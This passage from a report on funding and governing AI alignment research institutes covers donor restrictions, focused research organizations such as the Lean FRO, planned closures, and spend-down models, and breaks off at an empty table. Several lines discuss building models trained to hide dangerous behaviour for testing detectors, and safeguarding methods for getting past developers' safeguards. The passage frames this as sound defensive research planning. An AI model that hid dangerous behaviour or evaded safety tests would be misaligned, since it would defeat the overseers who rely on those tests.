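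Family members sued Princeton in 2002, after both Marie and her husband Charles had died. By then the fund had grown to hundreds of millions of dollars. The family argued that Princeton had spent the money on other things and that too few graduates went into the careers the gift was meant to support. Princeton replied that it had followed the terms and that the family was reading them too narrowly.

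The two sides settled in December 2008, shortly before trial, so no court decided whether Princeton had broken the terms. Princeton kept the fund for its public affairs school and gained full control of it. It agreed to pay $40 million towards the family's legal costs and $50 million to a new family foundation that would prepare students for government work.

The family could fight much longer than Hughes's estate because its members sat on the board that managed the gift. They held three of the seven seats, so they could challenge Princeton in court but could not outvote it. The parties also disagreed about how to measure success. They had not settled in advance how many graduates had to enter government, and a university can teach international affairs well without controlling what jobs its graduates take.

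An alignment patron could face the same problem with a condition such as "research that reduces catastrophic risk from AI". Nobody can measure that reduction directly, so a dispute could last for years. It would be easier to enforce concrete conditions, such as a ban on selling AI models, a duty to publish safety findings, or a limit on income from AI developers.

### Why missions drift, and when they should

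Institutes often drift toward what their next funder wants. If a funder pays for applications and not for basic research, managers will write more proposals about applications, as Ai2 may now have to do. An endowment weakens this pressure, but it doesn't stop a board from gradually appointing people with different interests, or staff from preferring the work that brings them prizes and job offers.

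Founders can also cause an institute to drift from its purpose. Hughes tried to use a medical charity in a dispute over nuclear tests. The Simonses changed direction for better reasons. They started their foundation in 1994 as a general vehicle for their giving and had settled on basic science by 2004. If founders permanently fix an institute's purpose in its first year, they can't change it in response to what they learn later.

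A narrow purpose protects against successors who find the original problem boring, unfashionable or inconvenient. It also gives an attorney general or a court something definite to enforce. This protection could be valuable for an alignment institute, because companies have a commercial interest in research that makes AI more capable, and people can describe much of that research as safety work.

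A narrow purpose may outlast the question behind it. Suppose a patron gives $100 million solely to study the internal computations of today's language models, and five years later developers have switched to a very different kind of system. Researchers could still study the old models, so the purpose would not be impossible to carry out. To change it, the institute would have to convince a court that it had become wasteful. HHMI's broad charter let it add neuroscience as a major area in the 1980s without asking a judge.

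A charter's purpose can also be too broad. If a charter promised only "AI for the benefit of humanity," the institute could abandon alignment research for weather forecasting or medical software. That work could be worthwhile, but it would not replace the alignment research the patron had paid for.

A patron can avoid much of this by naming the problem and leaving the method open. The institute's stated purpose could be "to find out whether AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and to make them do so". That would allow theory, experiments on models, and methods nobody has invented yet, but exclude most commercial products. If the patron prefers a particular method, a separate gift could support it and become unrestricted after five years. The institute could then change methods without going to court.

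### What separates durable institutes from fragile ones

The best-supported difference between the cases is that HHMI and the Simons Foundation owned a great deal of capital when their founders died, while IHES and Ai2 did not and had to depend on what later funders wanted to support.

However, owning Hughes Aircraft was not enough to make HHMI a good institute. It owned the company for more than two decades under Hughes but did little with it, because he controlled both. The board that sold the company included outsiders with reputations of their own. The Simons Foundation is less independent of its founding family, but most of its trustees are scientists with careers elsewhere. An alignment institute that copied the foundation's rule about scientific trustees would also need a rule about ties to AI developers, since many leading AI researchers work for them or own shares in them.

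The case for defining an institute's purpose as a problem rather than a method is weaker. HHMI, IHES and the Simons Foundation all had broad scientific purposes, so none of them shows what would have happened to a similar institute tied to one method. The Buck and Robertson disputes involved restrictions on a place and on students' careers, which are only loosely comparable to a restriction on research method.

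Five or six cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since the two most durable institutes were also by far the richest. Their wealth may have let them survive mistakes that would have closed a smaller institute. None of these cases tested whether successors would let researchers publish something that embarrassed the founder's family or business, which could be the most important question for alignment.

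Some precautions take so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify them. A patron can name the next trustees, specify how they will choose their successors, and transfer the capital while still alive. Hughes could have settled who would control HHMI by signing one page. Because he didn't, HHMI had no undisputed board for almost eight years, which is longer than some forecasters expect alignment researchers to have before AI surpasses the best human experts.

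## What focused research organizations have produced so far

A focused research organization (FRO) has at most about seven years to finish its work, so its founders seldom have to plan for successors. Since 2021, Convergent Research, the nonprofit behind most FROs, has raised almost $400 million and launched about a dozen. The Lean FRO has the best-documented results. It develops Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs and is now used by several AI companies, but Lean was already ten years old when the FRO was founded. Most of the evidence about the other FROs comes from the people who run them.

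### Between universities and companies

The idea for focused research organizations came out of brain research. Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne worked in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, where they tried to start large brain-mapping projects. They concluded that hardly anyone would pay for a medium-sized team of engineers to build scientific tools, according to MIT (2025).

*Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) explains why some research products go unmade. Universities reward work that individuals can take credit for, so a biologist who spends five years making a measurement cheaper for everyone else may end up with few papers. Companies reward teamwork, but they need products they can sell. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) describes the missing products as neither profitable nor publishable.

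Rodriques and Marblestone asked the US government to create 16 FROs for about $1 billion. Each would have a chief executive and a full-time staff from both industry and academia, and would cost $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. A fixed end date would keep each FRO from drifting into other work. If the staff discovered something interesting outside the FRO's goal, they would share it with other scientists and return to their planned work, whereas an HHMI investigator could drop everything else to pursue it.

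Rodriques is now less strict about the rules. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, he says that a mission may need three years or seven, and that founders may run three separate projects if the mission requires it.

### How Convergent starts an FRO

Convergent Research first uses interviews, workshops and open calls to look for missing tools that are holding back a whole field. Its leaders think there are 100 to 200 problems of the right size. Convergent's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) gives one version of the reasoning, multiplying 20 fundamental fields by a few bottlenecks each. The estimate is a guess, since nobody has counted the bottlenecks.

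According to Convergent Research's *Get involved*, Convergent tries to match each idea with a donor, who can anchor a new FRO with $10 million or more, rather than funding FROs itself. Once a donor is interested, Convergent helps the founders write a full technical proposal, which outside experts then review. A good idea that attracts no donor goes no further, so founders depend heavily on donors before launch. They depend on them less afterwards because Convergent tries to raise as much of the budget as possible at the start.

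After launch, Convergent remains the FRO's parent body, sits on its board, deals with funders and can help replace its leadership. Marblestone and colleagues advise founders to set several kinds of milestone. Some are targets for the FRO's eventual effect on its field. Others are go/no-go points, where the team tests whether its basic premise holds and may abandon the project early. Smaller milestones in between help the team decide when to try another approach.

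Convergent Research reports that more than 30 donors have contributed to the total of almost $400 million. Split evenly among 12 FROs, this would be about $33 million each, although some of it presumably pays for Convergent's own staff. If the same money were an endowment with a 5% payout, it would provide about $20 million a year, which would permanently support fewer than three teams of the usual size.

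### Results in biology and other sciences

Marblestone and colleagues published a list of results in autumn 2025. The table gives six of the nine FROs on it.

| FRO | Goal | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Make brain wiring maps a hundred times cheaper | A new method for tracing neurons |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Make protein measurements in single cells a hundred times cheaper | More than 27 times as many samples analysed together |
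| Cultivarium | Grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth conditions from a genome |
| EvE Bio | Map how approved drugs act on human proteins | The largest public dataset of its kind |
| Forest Neurotech | Image and influence the brain with ultrasound | First functional images of a human brain from an ultrasound chip |
| Dragonfly | Map faint matter in the universe | First observations with a prototype telescope |

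The Parallel Squared result has the clearest number, but accounts of it differ. Marblestone and colleagues wrote that the institute had raised the number of samples scientists could run in parallel. Marblestone later told the Federation of American Scientists that FROs had improved the "cost-performance" of protein analysis 27-fold. By July 2026, the federation's chief executive, Daniel Correa, was calling this a 27-fold reduction in cost in the federation's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026).

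Running samples together saves machine time, but scientists still have to prepare each one. If machine time made up 80% of the cost, running 27 samples at once would make each only about four times cheaper. The institute may have saved more than that in other ways, but the number of parallel samples alone isn't evidence of a 27-fold saving.

E11 Bio, which Payne leads, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that work like barcodes, so software can tell neighbouring cells apart. The team has used the method to map part of a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. This shows that the method works on real tissue, but not yet that it can deliver the hundredfold saving, which depends on the cost of a much larger map.

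Scientists don't know how to grow many microbes in a laboratory, and Cultivarium's software is meant to help. Releasing it met one of the FRO's aims, but a count of the new species that other laboratories had grown with it would be better evidence of its usefulness. Outsiders can judge EvE Bio's dataset more easily, because anyone can download it and repeat some of the measurements.

Nearly all these accounts come from Convergent, the FROs or their supporters. Marblestone told MIT that the first tools were concrete evidence for the model "because no other entity could have released these tools". As with Janelia's deletion test, the people making this claim run the organization.

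Wu reports that by 2023 the federation and Convergent had built a public database of FRO proposals they had vetted. Outsiders could test Marblestone's claim by checking how many of the unfunded proposals a university or company has since carried out. If most are still undone, the claim would look much stronger. Marblestone also thinks people should judge FROs over about ten years, and the oldest two, E11 Bio and Cultivarium, date from 2021.

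### The Lean FRO

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program of about 8,000 lines, called the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel is correct, a reader does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is especially useful when the author is an AI system.

Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013. For several years after 2015, only he and Sebastian Ullrich, who had started as a visiting master's student, added code to it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Meanwhile, volunteers built Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. It had more than 300 contributors and 1.56 million lines by June 2024, according to the Lean FRO. Many mathematicians thus relied on a system that very few people maintained, which is the kind of gap FROs are supposed to fill. De Moura and Ullrich founded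 the Lean FRO in July 2023.

*The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the project had published 25 releases and accepted more than 7,500 changes by January 2026. In 2025 the developers cut the memory needed to open Mathlib from six gigabytes to three. They also released grind, a tool that fills in routine steps of a proof. Within about five months it appeared more than 2,800 times in Mathlib. De Moura also counted over 50 university courses that use Lean and 90,000 installations of its main editing software since the start of 2024.

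The best evidence of Lean's value comes from organizations that had no reason to favor the FRO. Google DeepMind used Lean in 2024 when its AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the start-up Harmonic reached gold with it a year later. According to the Lean FRO's own history, Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026.

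The FRO deserves only part of the credit for these successes. Volunteers finished moving Mathlib to the current version of Lean the month the FRO began, and one of Lean's two major awards in 2025 was for a 2015 paper. The FRO's own contribution was mostly to make Lean faster, more reliable and easier to use as AI companies were starting to need it. One of those companies might have paid for similar engineering but could have kept the results to itself.

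In 2025, the investor Alex Gerko gave the Lean FRO $5 million for a three-year project by five engineers to improve its user interface. That comes to about $333,000 per engineer per year, close to the $320,000 per person that Flatiron once planned for.

Lean's newer donors include companies with a stake in it. Harmonic made its first donation in February 2026, and in July Amazon announced the largest single gift in the FRO's history. De Moura also works for Amazon's cloud computing division. These conflicts of interest are a small problem for a proof checker, because users who distrust the official kernel can check their proofs with one that other programmers wrote independently. An FRO that tested Amazon's AI models would have a much more serious conflict and would need to find most of its money elsewhere.

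### Government programmes in Britain and the United States

ARIA, the British research funder, chose its first FROs through a competition with Convergent. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five spent six months developing their plans. In April 2026 two of them launched with a total of £21 million, according to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026). Meridial received £14 million to build microscopes that can follow the connections between neurons in living animals, and Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. Neither has had time to produce much.

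The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a larger programme. NSF proposed it as Tech Labs in December 2025 and launched it as X-Labs in May 2026, with $1.5 billion over ten years, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NSF Launches $1.5 Billion Independent X-Labs Initiative Targeting Quantum and Sensing Technologies*. Each team starts with up to $1.5 million for planning, and the best can then receive up to $50 million a year, ExecutiveGov reports. Planning lasts nine to 12 months and the main phase two to three years, with a possible renewal, according to NSF. A team that received the maximum for three years would cost $150 million, so the budget would cover ten such teams.

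On December 7, 2026, NSF announced the first seven teams it intends to fund, all working on scientific instruments. They include Theia Labs, a Convergent project to map proteins and sugars inside tissues. These are planning awards, so NSF will not choose which teams to support on a large scale for at least nine months.

X-Labs also differs from the original FRO idea in that NSF wants teams to go beyond publications and datasets and develop "commercially viable platforms" that private investors will support. Many alignment tools would have few paying customers. None of the programme's first five topics is AI safety, although one is AI for physical systems.

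The programme has several critics. Correa reports that Pierre Azoulay, one of the economists who compared HHMI investigators with prize winners, argued in *Science* that government may be the wrong funder for expanding independent laboratories. Others fear that X-Labs will take money from universities. Correa replies that the programme accounts for only about 2% of NSF's research budget and that the money comes from the directorate that runs it. The federation published the original FRO proposal, so it is not a neutral judge. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported in summer 2026 that NSF was accepting proposals before it had written the criteria for the main phase.

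### Which alignment projects would suit an FRO

Convergent rejects projects that a university laboratory could do with more money or that a start-up could sell. It also warns applicants against hiring 20 excellent researchers to follow their own ideas in the same building, and against working directly on a field's biggest challenge. Both plans might appeal to an alignment funder. Marblestone advises founders to answer the question "What will you build?"

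Some alignment projects have a good answer. The milestones below are illustrations of what a funder might ask for.

| Project | Possible milestone | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation tools | Ten outside groups test the same model and get matching results | Good |
| Interpretability software | Researchers can study a model ten times larger for the same cost | Good |
| Datasets for testing safety methods | 200 models with known hidden flaws, ready for other groups to use | Good |
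| Proof-checking infrastructure | A checked proof that the software confining an AI agent meets its specification | Good |
| Finding out what alignment requires | Nobody can write one in advance | Poor |

Evaluation tools need the kind of constant maintenance that Flatiron's engineers provide. An FRO also normally makes its products public, so AI developers could train their models on the test questions, which would make a good score mean much less. The FRO could publish its software and keep some of the questions secret, but somebody would then have to guard and replace those questions after the FRO closed.

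A team building interpretability software can easily measure whether its program runs faster or handles larger models, but it is harder to tell whether the program correctly explains why a model behaved as it did. A collection of models with planted flaws would help, because the team would know the right answers. A method that finds planted flaws might still miss those that arise naturally.

Proof checking is the area of alignment research closest to work that an FRO has already done. Engineers already use Lean to verify cryptographic software, and they could apply the same methods to programs that restrict what an AI agent can do. In the Lean FRO's Hex project, a growing set of algebra programs, people write the specifications and AI agents write the code and proofs (Lean FRO, 2026). This works because mathematicians can state exactly what an algebra program should do. Nobody can yet specify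 "does what people intend" as exactly, so a checked proof can cover the software around a model far more easily than the model's aims.

The same problem rules out an FRO for the most basic alignment research. A team studying whether training can make a powerful model reliably honest can't promise a product in year five, because it may discover in year two that it had misunderstood what honesty in a model means. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* describes a new alignment organization that wants to find principled reasons for confidence that a system is aligned. The organization is planning a large group of researchers, which is sensible for such a broad aim.

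*How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* is the original plan for X-Labs from the Institute for Progress, a US policy group. It separates awards for basic science institutions from awards for focused nonprofits that build tools. An alignment funder could do the same.

### Alignment proposals so far

None of the nine FROs on Marblestone and colleagues' list works mainly on alignment, and neither do ARIA's two. The closest proposal came from one of the five teams in ARIA's competition. That team worked on hardware-enabled governance of AI, which generally means building features into computer chips that help outsiders verify how the chips are used. These features could help governments enforce rules about AI, but they would not make a model more reliable. ARIA gave its two awards to other teams.

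Convergent reviews proposals for their risks to society and has ruled out three or four on those grounds. An alignment FRO would need the same kind of review. A set of models trained to hide dangerous behaviour could help researchers test detection methods, but it could also teach others how to hide such behaviour. Convergent's usual policy of free use for academic and nonprofit researchers might be unsafe for some of these models.

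### Whether milestones help or narrow research

Critics of project grants have long argued that milestones discourage bold work. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) makes this complaint about US federal agencies, arguing that their grants do too little to encourage high-risk research. In an interview with Ruiz for *A New Model for Science Funding* (2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, says that optimizing for one result assumes people know exactly what they want to build, and that this can leave them fragile when the future is hard to predict.

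In September 2026, the Lean FRO switched from yearly plans to six-month ones because its field was changing too fast. It also decided against building a debugger, a tool that helps programmers find mistakes, although users often asked for one, because AI agents had become good at finding the mistakes themselves. A contract that required the debugger would have wasted scarce engineering time.

Supporters of FROs reply that milestones force founders to name their product, its users and the result that would make them stop, so they find some weaknesses before spending $30 million. This is a good argument for tools, because users can tell whether a tool works. Milestones also help a funder end a failing project without judging the people involved.

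In alignment, however, a team could meet every milestone without making AI any safer. For example, it might build a test that catches 95% of the deceptive models in its own collection but misses new forms of deception in the next generation. The funder could reduce this risk by paying a separate group to build new test cases each year and judging the test on those. This would cost more and might embarrass the team, but it would come closer to measuring what the funder wants to know.

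A new FRO could finish too late to help if the shortest AI timelines are right. Convergent planned to open the call for British FROs in spring 2025, and the winners launched about a year later. An FRO that went through a similar process from January 2027 and then took three years would finish in early 2031. The Lean FRO was useful much sooner because it took over software that people already used. Funders who want quick results could look for an open-source evaluation or interpretability tool that many alignment researchers rely on but only one or two people maintain, and build the first alignment FRO around it.

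## How time-limited research organizations end

The Lean FRO's five-year mission ends in July 2028, but mathematicians and AI companies will still need somebody to fix Lean's bugs. An organization with a fixed term therefore needs a sunset, a planned end with arrangements for its people, tools and duties. In an interview with the Federation of American Scientists, Rodriques recalled that the original FRO proposal offered five years of funding up front, after which a team would "spin down or spin out". In practice, an FRO has five options when its term ends.

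| Ending | Staff | Data | Software upkeep | Unspent money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure with outputs published | All leave | Go to a public archive | Stops unless volunteers continue it | Goes to another charity, or to the donor if the gift terms say so |
| Transfer to a university or consortium | Some move, on the host's terms | Go to the host | The host's job, if somebody pays | Can follow the work if donors agree |
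| Conversion to a lasting nonprofit | Most can stay | Stay put | Continues while fundraising succeeds | Becomes a first reserve |
| Spin-off of a company | The company picks whom it wants | Published data stay public, new data may not | Covers what customers pay for | Stays with the charity |
| Renewal | Stay for another fixed term | Stay put | Continues until the next end date | Carries over |

In the United States, a charity that dissolves must pass its remaining assets to other charitable or public purposes. A company that takes over a charity's patents must normally pay a fair price. Convergent Research's policy of free research use still covers an FRO's original technology after a commercial deal, but not necessarily the company's later improvements.

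Becoming a lasting nonprofit takes money and administrative work. The preprint server arXiv is leaving Cornell University to become an independent nonprofit, and three philanthropic funders have committed $17.2 million over three to five years to support the move and arXiv's running costs, according to Boboris (2026). The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, had to give its board full legal and financial responsibility and arrange insurance and a succession plan, according to its *One year independent* (2026). A young FRO usually leaves these matters to Convergent.

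Some groups choose to continue on a smaller scale after their grants end. The Maintainers, a network of people interested in how society looks after its technology, ended its grant-funded period in 2025. Its *Concluding the Grant Funded Period* describes a volunteer-style steering committee and a study guide drawn from five years of work. This can keep a community together, but a committee is a poor substitute for engineers if other people's software depends on the group's.

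### The first FRO transitions

Marblestone and colleagues ask FRO founders to plan from the start for an ending as a permanent nonprofit (".org"), a state-supported service (".gov") or a company (".com"). Each FRO also recruits a committee of experts to help it find users and future homes for its tools. [C]Worthy, which models how the ocean absorbs carbon, already works with an established nonprofit, CarbonPlan, to package and distribute its models.

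In December 2025 Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that a small number of FROs had become new nonprofits and that the first big commercial spin-offs would follow soon. One of these, the brain-computer interface company Merge Labs, launched within weeks with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Its co-founders include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as well as Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, who had founded Forest Neurotech, the FRO that images the brain with ultrasound.

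Merge raised at least five times what a typical FRO spends over its lifetime, so the spin-off looks like a success as a way of getting technology into use. The same ending would be awkward for an alignment group. If the group's product were a test of AI models, a spin-off with the same backers would make OpenAI part-owner of a company that judges OpenAI's models. Forest was also less than three years old when Merge launched, so a spin-off can draw away an FRO's leaders well before the FRO's term ends.

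### Who will maintain Lean

Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* includes "long-term self-sustainability" for Lean in the FRO's five-year mission. The FRO's latest plan, which runs to February 2027, covers technical work and does not name a successor, though some of that work would make a handover easier.

A stable standard library, the basic code that other Lean programs build on, needs fewer people to maintain it. The Lean FRO intended to have a release candidate for version 1.0 by July 2026, along with a policy for keeping it stable. Its next plan still includes bringing basic parts of the library "close to stabilization", so this goal appears to be running late. The FRO is also making checks with independent kernels routine, which reduces users' dependence on one team. Mathlib, the library of mathematics, has a separate home. Alex Gerko gave $5 million to the Lean FRO and another $5 million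 to a Mathlib Initiative, which Renaissance Philanthropy would house, according to its *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

The Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year. At the $333,000 per engineer implied by Gerko's gift, a team that size costs about $3.7 million a year, and endowing it at a 5% payout rate would take $73 million. A maintenance crew of four would cost $1.3 million a year and need a $27 million endowment.

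Companies could pay for this. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* announced a gift large enough to run the eleven-person team for about a month. Amazon has promised "substantial, long-term" support, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, which gives no sum. Amazon uses Lean to verify the policy language that sets limits on its customers' AI agents, so it has a practical reason to keep paying. Ten companies paying $133,000 a year each could fund the crew of four without any one dominating it. De Moura told Computer Weekly that an independent nonprofit keeps Lean's worldwide community of contributors growing, and one dominant sponsor could put that at risk.

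### Two foundations that closed on purpose

Foundations have more experience of planned endings than research teams do. The Aaron Diamond Foundation gave away more than $200 million between 1987 and 1996 and then closed, as its founders had intended. Irene Diamond ran the spend-down after her husband Aaron died in 1984. About 40% of the money went to medical research, much of it on AIDS, when the disease was killing thousands of New Yorkers and treatments barely worked.

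The foundation's best-known creation is the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center, which opened in 1991 under the virologist David Ho. By 1996, Ho and his colleagues had helped show how fast HIV multiplies in the body and why combinations of drugs could control it. The centre became affiliated with Rockefeller University as the foundation closed, and moved to Columbia University around the start of 2020. It has continued for thirty years since the foundation closed, supported by the two universities and grants from other funders.

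This case is encouraging for anyone who wants to spend quickly on an urgent problem, but the circumstances were favorable. Ho was an unusually successful scientist, AIDS research had large government budgets to draw on, and Rockefeller had strong reasons to want him. An alignment group with less fame and no equivalent of the NIH funding its field could not assume that a university would take it in.

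The closure of Atlantic Philanthropies was much larger. Chuck Feeney, a duty-free retailer, moved nearly all of his fortune into the foundation in 1984, and its board decided in 2002 to spend everything. The foundation made its last grant commitments in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. Tony Proscio of Duke University followed the process in a series of reports. Grantees' dependence on Atlantic was a recurring problem, especially in places such as Ireland, where it had funded so much of the work on some causes that no other donor could readily replace it, even with years of notice.

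Atlantic tried to ease its closure for grantees with large final grants and help with fundraising. It also put more than $600 million into fellowship programmes, based mainly at universities, to continue part of its work for about two decades. A funder that closes an alignment programme could likewise leave funding for the few grantees whose work others rely on.

Closing can also make people franker. The Johnson Center for Philanthropy's *Time limited Foundations* (2021) quotes Ellen Friedman of the Compton Foundation, who said of its closure, "We have nothing to lose". An alignment group in its last year no longer has to please its funder. But its staff may be looking for jobs at AI developers, which would give them a new reason to be careful about what they publish.

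### An unplanned closure and a clean separation

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford did some of the earliest academic work on the risks of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed on April 16, 2024. A lack of money was not the obvious reason, since in 2018 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, had recommended a grant of up to £13.3 million.

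Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI for most of its life, wrote in a final report that the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising funds or hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Sandberg blamed years of friction between a fast-moving institute and a slow university administration. Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how best to organize its research, so the public account of the dispute comes mostly from one side. FHI could not move elsewhere as a whole and take its donors with it, because the university employed its staff and controlled whether it could hire.

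When the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed, its researchers moved to other universities, nonprofits and companies, and its website remains online as an archive. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had been part of FHI, did much better. It had left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, and it carried on with its own staff and funding. A team that leaves while its host is still functioning has time to set up payroll, contracts and a board, whereas FHI's last members had a few months.

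METR, which tests what AI models can do without human help, began in 2022 as a team led by Beth Barnes inside the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano had started for theoretical work. The team's work came to differ greatly from the center's theoretical research, with engineers running experiments on developers' models. In September 2023 the team announced that it would become a separate charity, and it took the name METR that December. The Alignment Research Center kept its theory programme.

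In METR's case, both sides wanted the separation, and the team kept its leader and continued the same work. Comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because FHI was in conflict with its host and METR wasn't. But a host that can veto hiring can also prevent an orderly exit, so a group inside a university should get the terms for leaving in writing while relations are good.

### Why the last two years go badly

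People start looking for jobs before their contracts end, and the best offers go to those who look early. Each departure makes it harder for the rest to finish, which gives them a reason to leave too. Suppose a team of 20 begins its last 18 months and each person has a 3% chance of leaving in any month. The expected number left at the end is:

20 × 0.97¹⁸ = 11.6

If the monthly chance were 1%, nearly 17 would remain.

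A five-year organization whose projects take two years also can't start a new one after year three, so it spends the last 40% of its life only finishing existing work. Convergent expects people to accept a short-lived employer because success would make them the leading experts in a new field. This may be true of the founders of a successful FRO, but it is less reassuring to an accountant or a junior engineer.

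The usual way to keep staff from leaving early is retention pay, a bonus for staying until an agreed date. It works best for people whose other offers are only somewhat better. A $100,000 bonus won't keep a researcher if an AI developer offers several times that, so the group should plan for some early exits and have a second person who understands each important system. Announcing the closure early has a drawback, because it gives staff longer to look for other jobs. But an FRO's staff know the end date when they join, and a vague promise of renewal would make them distrust the managers later.

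Every dataset, program and contract should also have a named successor. IOI, a nonprofit that supports shared infrastructure for open research, set up a committee of at least five people for its separation from its host, Code for Science & Society. The committee was to oversee the handover of operations, finances, intellectual property and other assets, then disband.

Closing an organization requires a budget. Full Frame, a US charity that chose to close while it still had money, raised just over $1 million more to do so, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why one charity chose to wind down while still flush with cash*. Some donors agreed quickly, others took persuading and a few refused, so it is safer to set the money aside at the beginning.

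### A five-year timetable for an alignment group

Take a group of 20 people with $35 million, starting in January 2027 and building tools to test AI models. It could reserve $5 million for its own ending:

retention pay: 20 × $100,000 = $2 million

software upkeep after closure: 2 engineers × 3 years × $333,000 = $2 million

custody of sensitive material: 10 years × $100,000 = $1 million

The other $30 million pays for five years at $6 million a year, or $300,000 per person.

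| Year | Main research task | Preparation for the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Build a first version | Put the reserve in a separate account; list every asset and a possible successor |
| 2028 | Test it on several developers' models | Have an outside group install and run it without help |
| 2029 | Improve it for outside users | Start no two-year projects after December; apply the decision rule that month |
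| 2030 | Finish the main experiments | Sign transfer agreements; give each employee a leaving date |
| 2031 | Publish results and fix faults | Let successors run everything for six months while staff can still help; pay bonuses |

A panel that excludes employees and major donors should make the decision in December 2029, since employees want to keep their jobs and donors may want to protect their reputations. The panel would check whether at least three outside groups had used the tools on newly released models that year, and whether a suitable organization had agreed to take over the tools with two years of funding.

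If both conditions hold, the group prepares to transfer the tools to a university, a new nonprofit or a company. If people use the tools but nobody will take them over, the group stops adding features, simplifies maintenance and relies on the reserve. If hardly anybody uses them, the group closes at the end of 2030, a year early, which frees about $6 million for other alignment work. Renewal should require a new goal and at least half the money from new funders, because the original donor may find it hard to admit that the work is finished.

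This rule suits tools better than discoveries. A group might correctly show that a popular safety method fails, and have few users for that reason. The panel should count that as a success and judge whether anything is left to investigate. It should also refuse a transfer that would give a developer control over tests of its own models. If AI progress speeds up sharply, the panel could meet a year earlier.

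### Duties that outlast the organization

Most of the group's work can stop on the last day. Its seminars, new experiments and feature requests need no successor. Some duties can't lapse so easily:

- **Sensitive results and models.** A method for getting past a developer's safeguards, or a model trained to hide dangerous behaviour, needs a secure keeper or verified deletion.
- **Secret test questions.** They need a guardian for as long as anyone relies on the scores.
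- **Unfixed vulnerabilities.** Somebody has to keep pressing the developer to repair a flaw, and decide when to warn others.
- **Confidentiality agreements and personal data.** Legal obligations to developers and research volunteers may continue for years after the staff have gone.
- **Security updates.** Software that confines AI agents is dangerous to abandon while people still run it.

Several of these should not be published, although the standard advice for a closing research group is to publish everything. A government safety institute or a university with secure storage could keep them, provided it has agreed in advance who may see the material and when to destroy it. The handover has to happen before the group's last security engineer leaves, which in this timetable means the first half of 2031.

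## Models of how fast a safety fund should spend

A patron who could fund several five-year research groups has to choose how fast to spend without knowing how much time alignment research has left. Spending too slowly could leave most of the money unused when advanced AI arrives, while spending too fast could force the institute to close years before then. A few researchers have adapted economic models of saving to this problem. Their answers range from spending nothing for decades to spending a third of the fund each year, largely because they assume different arrival dates for AI.

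### The simplest model

Suppose a fund pays for alignment research and invests whatever it hasn't yet spent. Research counts if it happens before advanced AI arrives, and any money left at that point is worth nothing. The best share of the fund to spend each year depends on three numbers:

- r is the yearly return on investments, after inflation.
- h is the hazard rate, the yearly chance that advanced AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet.
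- η (the Greek letter eta) measures how quickly the returns to research spending diminish. If η is 1, doubling the budget halves the value of the next dollar. If η is 2, doubling the budget cuts it to a quarter.

The formula is:

spending rate = [h − (1 − η) × r] / η

To see where it comes from, compare a dollar spent today with a dollar saved for a year. The saved dollar grows by r but has a chance h of being too late. If r is larger than h, the fund gains by moving some spending to later years, until diminishing returns cancel the advantage. At that point the yearly budget grows at a rate of (r − h)/η. If h is larger than r, the budget shrinks at that rate instead. The fund's capital grows at r minus the spending rate. A fund that always spends the same share of its capital must have a budget and a capital that grow at the same pace, so:

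r − spending rate = (r − h) / η

Rearranging this gives the formula. When η is 1, the spending rate is h and doesn't depend on the return. A higher return makes saving more attractive, but it also makes the fund richer, so it can spend more now, and the two effects cancel out.

In the model, the choice between a permanent endowment and a spend-down also depends on how h compares with r. If they are equal, the best policy for any value of η is to spend exactly the returns, as a permanent endowment does. If h is higher than r, the capital should shrink, and if h is lower, it should grow.

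### What today's forecasts imply

A constant hazard rate equals 0.69 divided by the number of years until a forecaster's median date, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. That is 13 or 14 years away, which gives a hazard rate of about 5% per year.

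The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A median arrival date two years away is slightly later than the low end of that range implies, and it corresponds to a hazard rate of about 35% a year.

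The table applies these rates to a fund of $160 million that earns 5% a year after inflation.

| Median arrival | Hazard rate | Yearly spending if η = 1 | Yearly spending if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
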